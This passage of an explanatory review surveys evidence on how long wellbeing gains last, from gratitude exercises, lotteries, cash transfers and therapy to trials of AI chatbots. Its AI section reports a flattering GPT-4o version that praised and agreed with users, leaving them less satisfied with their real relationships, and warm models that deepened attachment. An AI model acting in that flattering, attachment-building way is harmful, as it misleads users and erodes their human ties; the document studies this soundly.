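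The older research seems more trustworthy for some exercises than for others. Combining small studies works only if the unsuccessful ones are also available, and Sin and Lyubomirsky's .29 is an example of the overestimate that results when they aren't. For gratitude, the large recent trials confirmed that a small effect exists, and the meta-analysis by Choi and colleagues, which includes many older studies, gave a reasonable idea of its size. For kind acts, the older average now looks too high. According to the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, the 2023 review shows only that the evidence for the strategies is thin, not that any of them fail.

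Folk and Dunn are leading the Global Happiness Megastudy, which will compare many strategies at once in far more countries than earlier research. Positive News' *What's the true secret to happiness?* says the project aims to be the largest and most diverse study ever done on improving happiness. The team does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

### How long the gains last

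Few trials have measured wellbeing after the exercises ended. In Bolier and colleagues' review, the effect on subjective wellbeing was 0.34 at the end and 0.22 after three to six months. Weiss, Westerhof and Bohlmeijer (2016), in *Can We Increase Psychological Well-Being?*, found a similar decline in the effect on eudaimonia, or purpose and good functioning. Across 27 trials, that effect was 0.44 at first and 0.22 after two to ten months. Many of those trials tested programmes closer to therapy, and about half of them involved people with psychological or physical health problems.

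Taken at face value, a drop from 0.34 to 0.22 in about four and a half months means that the effect halves roughly every seven months. If an exercise starts with a gain of 0.4 points and fades at that rate, it produces

0.4 × (7 ÷ 12) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.34 wellbeing-years

in total. That is probably generous for a short exercise. The first figure comes from 28 studies and the second from only six, with 627 people between them, and three of the six tested something more substantial: a group course for lonely older people, a ten-week self-help programme for frail older people, and group therapy for students with symptoms of depression. The 0.22 therefore says little about how long a week of gratitude lists keeps working.

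In 2005, Martin Seligman and colleagues made the best-known claim that these exercises have lasting effects. They recruited people online and assigned them to spend a week on one of five exercises or on a placebo task, writing about early memories. People who listed three good things each night, or used their strengths in new ways, were happier and less depressed than the placebo group for up to six months. A third exercise, the gratitude visit, had a large effect that lasted about a month.

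Those groups were small, with 59 people listing good things, 66 using their strengths in new ways and 70 doing the placebo task. A difference between two groups of this size is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.7 points. If the true effect is smaller than that, any significant result overestimates it.

Myriam Mongrain and Tracy Anselmo-Matthews repeated two of the exercises in 2012 and added a comparison group that wrote about happy memories. The exercises produced lasting gains in happiness, but so did writing about happy memories. The exercises also reduced depression no more than the control task did. So the choice of exercise may matter less than thinking about something pleasant each day or expecting to feel better.

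Dropout makes the long follow-ups even harder to interpret. Bolier and colleagues' review lists dropout rates of 29% for the 2005 trial, 75% for the larger project that included Mongrain's repeat, and 74% for another online trial, which tested nine exercises. Suppose 100 people start an exercise and 75 drop out. If the remaining 25 gained 0.4 points and the others gained nothing, the average gain is only 0.1 points, but an analysis of those who stayed would give 0.4. Only three of the 39 studies in the review tried to analyze results for everyone who had started.

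Even less evidence exists on how long the benefits of kindness exercises last. Most of the experiments that Curry and colleagues reviewed measured wellbeing straight afterwards. One exception is a workplace study in Spain by Joseph Chancellor and colleagues, in which some employees did kind things for their co-workers. Both the givers and the receivers reported benefits that lasted at least two months after the experiment. However, there were only 16 givers, and Curry and colleagues could not get the figures needed to calculate an effect size.

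### Why the gains fade

In most of these trials, people stop the exercise after a week or two, and researchers measure their wellbeing again months later. If a gain has disappeared by then, it may be because people stopped the exercise rather than because they adapted.

Comparing shorter and longer programmes gives a rough test of whether people get used to the exercises within weeks. If they do, programmes that run for months should show smaller effects by the end. In Bolier and colleagues' review, the average effect on subjective wellbeing was 0.35 for programmes of up to four weeks, 0.24 for those of up to eight weeks and 0.43 for longer ones, with no clear trend. These results don't support rapid adaptation, but the longer programmes often included coaching or group meetings, which could have made up for any loss of novelty.

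The University of Bristol runs a course that teaches students about happiness research and has them practise exercises such as gratitude and meditation. Catherine Hobbs, Hood and colleagues found that students who took the course ended it with higher wellbeing than students on a waiting list. In a 2024 follow-up of 228 students, one to two years after the course, the gain had disappeared on average. But about half said they still practised what they had learned, and these students had kept their gains.

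That pattern suggests that people stop doing the exercises rather than adapt to them, but the students chose whether to continue. If students who are having a good year for unrelated reasons find it easier to keep up a routine, those who continued would be happier than those who gave up even if the exercises did nothing after the first month. Seligman and colleagues also found that people who carried on by choice did best at six months, and the same doubt applies. A better test would teach everyone the exercise, then randomly assign some people to continue and others to stop, and follow both groups for a year or more.

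If people do not adapt, someone who kept doing the exercise for ten years could maintain a gain of 0.4 points throughout, for a total of 4 wellbeing-years. That is about twelve times the total from the fading gain above. However, most people in the online trials dropped out long before ten years.

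## What has produced lasting gains when tested?

A wellbeing exercise works only while people keep doing it, and most people stop. A change in someone's income, home or health can continue without any effort, so its effect has a better chance of lasting. People usually choose such changes, which makes it hard to isolate their effects. But researchers have found or run lotteries that assigned money, housing or treatment, and in a few cases they followed up with participants years later.

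### Lottery winners in Sweden

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared only players who had the same chance of winning. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month. In another, they compared people who won large prizes with people who won small ones in the same year and under the same rules. The questionnaire's cover letter didn't mention lotteries, so winners had no particular reason to think of their prize when they rated their lives.

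A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or 0.07 points on the 0 to 10 scale (margin of error 0.02 to 0.12 points). The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and could be zero.

The gain is small partly because $100,000 paid out evenly over 20 years comes to only about $6,000 a year, and the typical household in the study already had $47,000 a year. If the same percentage rise in income always has the same effect, the results imply that permanently doubling a household's income would raise life satisfaction by about half a point and happiness by about 0.2 points. Ordinary surveys show a similar difference in life satisfaction between richer and poorer Swedes, but a much larger difference in happiness.

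The gain showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.11 points per $100,000. This doesn't mean the gain grows over time, because people who won earlier may differ from more recent winners in other ways. Winners became less pleased with their finances as the years passed, but financial satisfaction still accounted for most of the effect on life satisfaction. They spent the money slowly, and the extra wealth was still detectable well over a decade later. They also worked slightly less for many years.

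Small samples and small prizes explain much of the disagreement among earlier lottery studies. The famous 1978 study, rescaled to a $100,000 prize, gives almost the same estimate for happiness as the Swedish study. A later British study implies that $100,000 would raise life satisfaction by 2.7 points after two years, nearly 40 times the Swedish figure. But its winners won only about $5,800 on average, so rescaling to $100,000 multiplies any chance difference in their life satisfaction by 17.

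Lindqvist and colleagues also checked whether unequal steps on the scale could produce their result. The effect disappeared only when they stretched the bottom of the scale until the gap between the 0.1th and 1st percentiles was over 100 times the gap between the 10th and 99.9th.

### Cash in poor countries

Money does far more for people who have very little. The largest review of cash transfers and wellbeing in poorer countries, by McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022), covered 45 studies with 116,999 people in Africa, Latin America and Asia. It found that transfers raised subjective wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07, according to *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American research on cash and young people's mental health. Transfers that were larger relative to a family's income had larger effects. Another meta-analysis, by Romero (2021), found an average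 effect of 0.115 in poorer countries. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of 73 programmes and found gains in psychological wellbeing, food security, assets and schooling.

*Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the Malawian government's cash transfers among 3,365 very poor households. A lottery picked half of the village groups in the study to receive the transfers. After 17 months and about a year's worth of payments, carers in those villages were more satisfied with their lives than carers in the other villages, and more likely to expect a better future. The researchers looked for a single cause, such as more food or more hope, but none that they tested explained the gain.

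The best estimate of how long the effect lasts comes from a 2020 version of the McGuire review, summarised by the Happier Lives Institute. Across 38 studies, it found an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations about two years after the transfers began. A straight line fitted to the results at different dates reaches zero after about seven years. However, only one study followed people for more than five years, and the decline was not statistically clear when lump sums and monthly payments were analysed separately.

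A decline also does not mean that people adapted. The monthly programmes paid out for two years on average, so many recipients were probably getting poorer again by the later surveys. The Happier Lives Institute estimated that a $1,000 transfer produces 0.87 wellbeing-years in total, or 0.76 if a standard deviation is 2 points rather than the 2.3 it used. Winning $1,000 in the Swedish lottery would produce about 0.014 wellbeing-years over 20 years.

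### Monthly payments in the United States and Germany

Two trials in rich countries each paid people roughly $1,000 a month for three years, and they reached opposite results.

In the American trial, 1,000 adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month from November 2020, while 2,000 others received $50. The payments added about 40% to the average recipient's household income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients had higher life satisfaction and better moods in the first year. In the second year the gains were smaller and no longer statistically significant. By the end, recipients scored slightly below the comparison group, though not significantly so. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in the trial's data on stress and mental health. It could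 rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations over the three years combined.

This looks like adaptation, because the money was still arriving when the gains disappeared. *escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, a discussion of the trial on a web forum, calls adaptation "a very strong contender" but also raises possibilities such as regret or dread of the payments ending. The first year also fell in the worst of the pandemic, when extra cash may have been unusually useful. And recipients' finances didn't improve much. They worked one or two hours less a week, saved little and ended up with $1,000 to $2,000 more debt than the comparison group.

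Smaller payments in the United States have mostly had no measurable effect on wellbeing. In *How effective is more money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave some people a single payment of $500 or $2,000 and others nothing, and found no effect on psychological wellbeing. They point out that poverty causes lasting problems, such as isolation, that are hard to fix quickly. In the Baby's First Years trial, when the babies were a year old, mothers who received $333 a month were no less distressed than mothers who received $20 a month.

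In the much smaller German trial, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*) followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month and 1,580 who didn't. All were aged 21 to 40, had modest incomes and lived alone when they joined. The payments raised life satisfaction by 0.35 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points. An index of mental health, purpose and satisfaction was 0.38 standard deviations higher during the payments, 0.33 higher six months after they stopped and 0.36 higher after 18 months.

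The effect on people's satisfaction with their income did fade, from 0.68 standard deviations after six months to 0.35 by the end of the payments and 0.13 a year and a half later. Meanwhile, recipients slept better, felt more in control of their lives and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Bohmann and colleagues think these changes sustained themselves after the payments stopped, but savings may be a simpler explanation. Recipients saved €447 a month more than the comparison group, or about €16,000 over three years, so many were still financially better off at the last survey. Nobody yet knows whether the gain will outlast the savings.

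The German result has other weaknesses. The researchers' public plan listed a biological measure of stress, cortisol in hair, but not the wellbeing questionnaires, and too few participants gave hair samples. More than two million people had signed up for the trial, and those who missed out knew it. Their life satisfaction fell slightly, which accounts for about a fifth of the difference between the groups. Bohmann and colleagues examined disappointment as an explanation and consider it unlikely.

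Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two trials. Allowing for the margin of error, the German effect on mental health is between 0.16 and 0.45, while the American effect is at most 0.03. Bohmann and colleagues point out that each German recipient had the money to themselves, whereas the American payments went to households of three people on average. German recipients also had public health insurance and a stronger safety net, so they could spend the money on improving their lives instead of on emergencies. And they didn't cut back on work, which gives people company and structure. These explanations are plausible, but the two groups differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. A trial could test the first explanation by making the same payment per person to people who live alone and people who don't.

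### Moving to a less poor neighbourhood

In the 1990s, the American government ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity, a lottery among 4,604 families who lived in public housing in very poor parts of five cities. The winners got a voucher that helped them rent a home elsewhere, though some could use it only in areas with little poverty. *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig, 2012) reports interviews with 3,273 of the adults 10 to 15 years later. The interviewers didn't know who had won.

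Adults in the voucher groups were happier by 0.098 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a 0 to 10 scale. The conversion is rough because the question allowed only three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. Only about half of these adults had used the voucher to move. If the offer did nothing for the rest, those who moved gained about 0.4 points. The moves had no detectable effect on income or employment, so money can't explain the gain.

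The two groups' surroundings had become much more alike by then. One year after the lottery, the average poverty rate in voucher families' neighbourhoods was 16 percentage points lower than in comparison families' neighbourhoods. After 10 to 15 years the gap was 3 points, mainly because comparison families had also moved to better areas. Years in a safer place may have done lasting good, or the remaining differences may have been enough to explain the gain in happiness, since adults in the voucher groups still had fewer housing problems and were less likely to feel unsafe during the day. The five-year survey didn't ask about happiness, so whether the gain was once larger is unknown.

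Ludwig found that a fall of 13 percentage points in neighbourhood poverty raised happiness by as much as the happiness gap between families whose incomes differ by $13,000. The comparison group's average income was $20,000. That happiness gap comes from ordinary surveys, and the Swedish lottery results suggest that such surveys exaggerate the effect of money on happiness. If the same is true of poor Americans, it would take more than $13,000 to raise their happiness as much as the move did.

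*Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families*, by Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, found that girls in these families did better on some measures and boys did worse, so the adults' gain may overstate the gain for the whole family.

### Moving to another country

Migrants change nearly everything about their surroundings at once. If everyone had a fixed set point, migrants' life satisfaction should stay near its old level after they move. In the 2018 World Happiness Report, John Helliwell and his co-authors compared immigrants' ladder ratings with those of people born in their new country. Across 117 countries, the two groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.96. Immigrants tended to be happier in countries where the locally born were happier, although the country they came from still made some difference.

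These surveys questioned migrants only after they had moved, so the results may partly reflect who migrates and who stays. A woman who rates her life 7 in Canada may have rated it 7 in a home country where the average is 5. Canada picks many of its immigrants for their skills, and miserable migrants may go home before anyone interviews them. The Tongan visa lottery avoids most of these problems. Its winners' happiness fell relative to the losers', although their mental health improved. This is a reason not to attribute the whole worldwide pattern to moving, though one small group of migrants can't disprove the pattern.

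### Psychotherapy for depression

Trials of depression treatment have some of the longest follow-ups. In a British trial, Nicola Wiles and colleagues studied 469 people whose depression had not improved with antidepressants. They offered half of them cognitive behavioural therapy on top of their usual care. In this therapy, patients learn to notice and change thoughts and habits that keep them depressed. After six months the therapy group averaged 18.9 on a depression questionnaire that runs up to 63, and the others averaged 24.5. Almost four years after the trial began, the averages were 19.2 and 23.4, so about three quarters of the difference remained. Only about half of the patients took part in the last survey, and if those who had relapsed after therapy were less likely to answer, the lasting benefit is smaller than these averages suggest.

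Therapy can also have lasting effects in poorer countries. Bhat, de Quidt and colleagues followed up with 775 depressed adults in India who had taken part in two trials of a short course of therapy. Four to five years after the trials, those who had received therapy were 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the comparison group.

Publication bias makes therapy look more effective than it is. Ellen Driessen and colleagues traced US government-funded trials of therapy for depression and found that almost a quarter had never been published. When they added the missing data, therapy's average effect against a comparison group fell from 0.52 to 0.39 standard deviations. That is still larger than the effect of any short wellbeing exercise, but it applies only to people who are already depressed.

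Many people recover from depression without therapy, so the comparison group tends to catch up over time. The measured effect of therapy can therefore shrink or disappear even if treated patients keep everything they gained. Those patients would still have benefited from recovering sooner.

### Shorter working weeks

The best-known trials of a four-day week have weaker comparison groups. In 2025, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and two colleagues reported on 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental health improved, compared with 285 employees at 12 organisations that kept their usual hours. But the organisations had volunteered, and employees who hoped to keep their extra day off had good reason to say the trial was going well.

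An earlier Swedish trial is more convincing because it assigned workplaces at random. Helena Schiller and colleagues studied 33 public-sector workplaces, some of which cut working hours by a quarter for 18 months at full pay. Employees whose hours were cut slept better and felt less stressed after nine months, and still did at 18 months. This suggests that people don't quickly get used to having more time, at least in how they sleep. Results for sleep and stress don't convert well into points of life satisfaction.

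### The gains in wellbeing-years

The estimates below treat one standard deviation as 2 points, except in Sweden, where the study reports 1.93. They give later years the same weight as earlier ones.

| Change | Compared with | Gain in points | Wellbeing-years per person | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 lottery prize, Sweden | Players with smaller prizes or none | 0.07 | 1.4 over 20 years | The gain is the same in every year |
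| $1,000 transfer, poorer countries | Mostly people without a transfer | About 0.2 after two years, for transfers of all sizes | 0.8 | The gain falls steadily to zero after seven years |
| €1,200 a month for three years, Germany | No payments | 0.7, then about 0.6 | 3.0 over 4.5 years | None of the gain after the last survey counts |
| $1,000 a month for three years, United States | $50 a month | Clear only in the first year | At most 0.2 | Mental health stands in for life satisfaction |
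| Offer of a housing voucher, United States | No offer | 0.2 | 2.5 over 12.5 years | The gain was the same throughout |
| Therapy for persistent depression, Britain | Usual care | 0.8, then 0.6 | 2 to 2.5 over four years | Symptoms stand in for life satisfaction |

For adults who used a voucher to move, the total would be about 5 wellbeing-years. Most of these figures are far above the 0.34 for a wellbeing exercise that people give up. The ranking among them is much less certain, because the German figure depends on 107 people and the voucher figure on a single survey. If the voucher's benefit built up slowly and averaged half its final size, its total would fall to about 1.3.

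The amounts of money also differ widely. Each German recipient got €43,200, so the gain was about 0.07 wellbeing-years per €1,000. That is about five times the Swedish figure per $1,000, but less than a tenth of the figure for poorer countries.

### Do gains last when a source of distress goes away?

People seem to adapt more slowly to bad conditions than to good ones, so a change that removes a continuing source of distress should have a lasting effect. The results of Moving to Opportunity fit this well. About three quarters of the families said getting away from gangs and drugs was one of their two main reasons for wanting to move, and the adults were still happier more than ten years later. The therapy results fit too. Depression often returns, but the treated patients in Britain and India were still doing better after about four years.

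The Swedish lottery produced a lasting gain in life satisfaction even though most players had comfortable incomes. The prizes had almost no effect at the bottom of the scale and mainly moved people from fairly satisfied to very satisfied. The German recipients weren't in great hardship either, as 94% of them had paid work at the start.

In some cases, a source of distress shrank and the gain faded anyway. In the Ugandan trial, the gain from walking aids was gone after a year. The American cash trial may not be such a case. Its recipients were poor, and over a quarter had recently skipped medical care because of the cost. Their food security improved at first, but Miller and colleagues found that by the end they were no better able to meet their food needs than the comparison group. The payments may have failed to raise wellbeing for long because they failed to keep this hardship away, in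 which case the trial doesn't count against the idea.

So removing distress is neither necessary for a lasting gain in life satisfaction nor enough to guarantee one. Relieving it may matter more for how people feel from day to day. Therapy directly reduced low mood, whereas the Swedish lottery winners rated their lives higher without clearly feeling better. The German trial is the main exception, because its recipients had better mental health as well as higher life satisfaction, even though they began with no obvious source of distress.

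## What have trials of AI systems found?

People drop most wellbeing exercises within weeks, and therapy is expensive and often hard to get. An AI system might ease both problems because it can suggest a new exercise every day, remind people to do it and talk through their worries with them at any hour for very little money. Researchers have begun to test whether this makes people happier. Most of their trials lasted between one conversation and six weeks, so they provide more evidence about short-term effects than about lasting ones.

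### Personal advice from GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran one of the largest trials. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 2,302 British adults into nine groups and gave each person one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies and interests. The model varied slightly across the eight advice groups. Some versions had extra safety instructions, some had instructions to suggest concrete steps, and some had access to what participants had written about themselves beforehand.

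Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. But the advice groups were no better off than the people who had talked about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and wellbeing into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (margin of error 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). If one unit of this score is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, personal advice probably added no more than 0.08 points on a 0 to 10 scale.

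People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. But the same was true in the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions and 59.5% of people said they had acted on them. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better soon afterwards. Giving the model personal information raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice given without it, but the personalised advice still did not raise wellbeing more than a chat about hobbies did.

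Average wellbeing rose after the conversations, but the rise had disappeared by the follow-up. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell whether the AI caused either change. Both kinds of conversation may have helped equally, or neither may have helped at all.

Rare but valuable successes can also be hard to see in an average. If one person in fifty used the advice to leave a miserable job and gained one point of life satisfaction, the average would rise by only 0.02 points, far too little for this trial to detect. Yet if that gain lasted ten years, it would come to 0.2 wellbeing-years per participant, a good result for 20 minutes of each person's time.

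### A month with a warmer or colder model

Several of the same researchers then studied what happens when people use an AI almost every day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a model behaved like a companion. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings anyone can download and modify. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it works. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added some multiple of it:

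new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector.

With λ at +1, the model joked, talked about feelings and experiences it claimed to have, and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Researchers can adjust λ to change the model's warmth in small, even steps, and users can't easily undo the change by asking the model to act differently.

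The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a model with one of five levels of warmth. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or British politics. After each conversation, they rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points higher in the twentieth.

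Apparent adaptation to the warm model explains only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points, because people came to like them more. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment grew over the same month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness rose in all groups, but it rose somewhat faster with warm models and was 6 points higher on average. People who had used a warm model were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3 on this scale.

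None of this detectably improved people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing to measure emotional health, and questionnaires on loneliness and social ties to measure social health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04 and could easily be due to chance. The topic mattered slightly more, as people who spent the month on emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics.

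These comparisons are between versions of an AI, so they don't show how a month of AI conversation affects people compared with none. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation and came back a month later. People who discussed politics all month had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better than this group's, and people who discussed emotional topics had about the same emotional health as this group. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the groups may have differed from the start.

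### How wanting can outlast liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the pull to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but not always. Someone who has checked their phone in every dull moment for years may still reach for it, even though they rarely enjoy what they find. Boredom is enough to trigger the pull they learned in the past, while their pleasure depends on what happens now.

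When wanting a pleasant activity outlasts liking it, people keep spending time on it while getting less and less from it. If they simply adapted to it, they would lose interest and look for something better. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while enjoying the model less. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person followed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

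The evidence for liking is stronger than the evidence for wanting. Sadness at the end of a conversation is an indirect sign of wanting more, since people may feel a little sad at the end of many things they don't later miss. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model.

### Better moods and the Flourish app

Other studies have had more positive results, especially straight after a conversation. Luettgau and colleagues cite Heffner and colleagues (2025) as an example of research in which talking to an AI made people feel better momentarily. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?* describes four chatbot exercises, including one on gratitude and one in which people retold their lives as a hero's journey. After a single conversation of eight to ten minutes, people rated their happiness, life satisfaction and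 sense of purpose higher than before. As with gratitude lists, an improvement measured minutes after a pleasant exercise may not last the day.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to either use Flourish, a wellbeing app, or join a waiting list, and took measurements over several weeks. The app's chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as writing in a journal, listing three good things or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked students to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks. On average, students used it on three or four days a week, for 5 to 20 minutes in total.

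Students with the app had more pleasant feelings than students on the waiting list, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. By the usual conversion, the six-week difference is about 0.7 points on a 0 to 10 scale. App users' loneliness also fell more, but their unpleasant feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not clearly change. Some of the benefit was protection from a decline. For example, a broad measure of good functioning fell slightly among students on the waiting list and held steady among app users.

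There are several reasons for caution. Six of the positive results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so if the app did nothing, chance would produce differences at least that large 2% to 5% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain all six, but the outcomes overlap, so they don't count as six separate confirmations. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so people who used the app may have improved partly because they expected to. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third owns shares in it. The trial also tested the AI together with the exercises it recommended, so we can't tell whether the AI added any benefit.

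*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial with a stricter comparison, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships.

### Therapy chatbots for people with symptoms

The largest gains come from chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to people who already have symptoms of depression or anxiety. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 trials with 5,686 adults. At the end of treatment, depression was 0.55 standard deviations lower than in the comparison groups, and anxiety was 0.26 lower. In the nine trials that also measured depression one to six months after treatment, the difference was 0.32. By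 then, the effect on anxiety was no longer clear.

If we let symptoms stand in for wellbeing, the effect on depression amounts to about 1.1 points at first and 0.6 points roughly two months later. At that rate the gain halves every three months, and its total is

1.1 × (3 ÷ 12) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.4 wellbeing-years.

That is close to the 0.34 for a short wellbeing exercise and far below the 2 to 2.5 in the British trial of human therapy. The chatbot figure is very rough. Only a third of the trials contributed data to the later measurement, so some of the apparent decline may come from comparing different sets of trials.

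The early figure may also be too high. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because participants usually knew which treatment they were getting. More than half of the trials analysed only people who finished. Other reviews found smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* includes an analysis of 18 trials that found an effect of 0.26 on depression.

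More advanced software hasn't clearly produced better results so far. In the trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, chatbots that followed fixed scripts reduced depression by 0.59 standard deviations, and those that used some form of AI reduced it by 0.52. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with young people, found no statistically clear effect from chatbots that generate their own replies. Few trials have tested such chatbots, so the estimate was very uncertain.

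*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT in a three-week trial of 147 adults. One group used the therapy app, one talked to ChatGPT as if it were a therapist, and one only answered questionnaires. Compared with the questionnaire-only group, depression fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the app and 0.44 with ChatGPT on one questionnaire, but there was no clear change on a second. Wellbeing rose by 0.12 with the app and 0.20 with ChatGPT, but both differences could be due to chance. The trial was too small to show whether talking to a chatbot raises wellbeing by the modest amounts that seem plausible.

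### Everyday use and loneliness

Most people talk to an AI without following a programme. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more ordinary use in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

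Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did the time people spent with others. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. This is the third of these trials in which discussing personal matters did no more good than other conversation, and in some respects did slightly worse.

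People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers didn't control how long people talked, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Averages may also hide a small group of heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

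A newer trial instead took AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 regular ChatGPT users between May and July 2026, paying some to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day. Browser software blocked 36 AI services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also met more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT. Their mood and general wellbeing did not clearly change.

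Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The former abstainers said they were still using AI less than the other group, although ChatGPT's records didn't clearly confirm this. The result is fairly weak evidence of harm from AI. Participants knew what they had given up, and all of them had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, which people who depend on it might refuse. Also, 86% of the two-week group answered the last survey during the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar results.

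Studies of companion chatbots follow people for longer but can't separate cause from effect. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports on a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. Heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, especially those who used the service mainly for companionship. People who found their use meaningful tended to have higher wellbeing.

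A follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to continue, and continued heavy use went with less time spent with other people and lower wellbeing. Through this path, users one standard deviation above average in early use were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower in later wellbeing. The researchers measured continued use, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so loneliness may have led to chatbot use instead of the other way round.

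An AI could also affect people's relationships without reducing the time they spend on them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them and praised them, and others with a neutral version. Those who used the flattering version were 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them, and the narrower gap between the two accounted for about 41% of the effect. This resembles the moving standard in theories of adaptation, since people who are used to an AI that always agrees may see their friends as worse listeners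 even if the friends have not changed.

### How the studies compare

Differences in design explain much of the apparent disagreement between these results.

| Study | People | Compared with | Length of use | AI system | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 British adults | A chat about hobbies | 20 minutes, once | GPT-4o | No advantage after 2–3 weeks |
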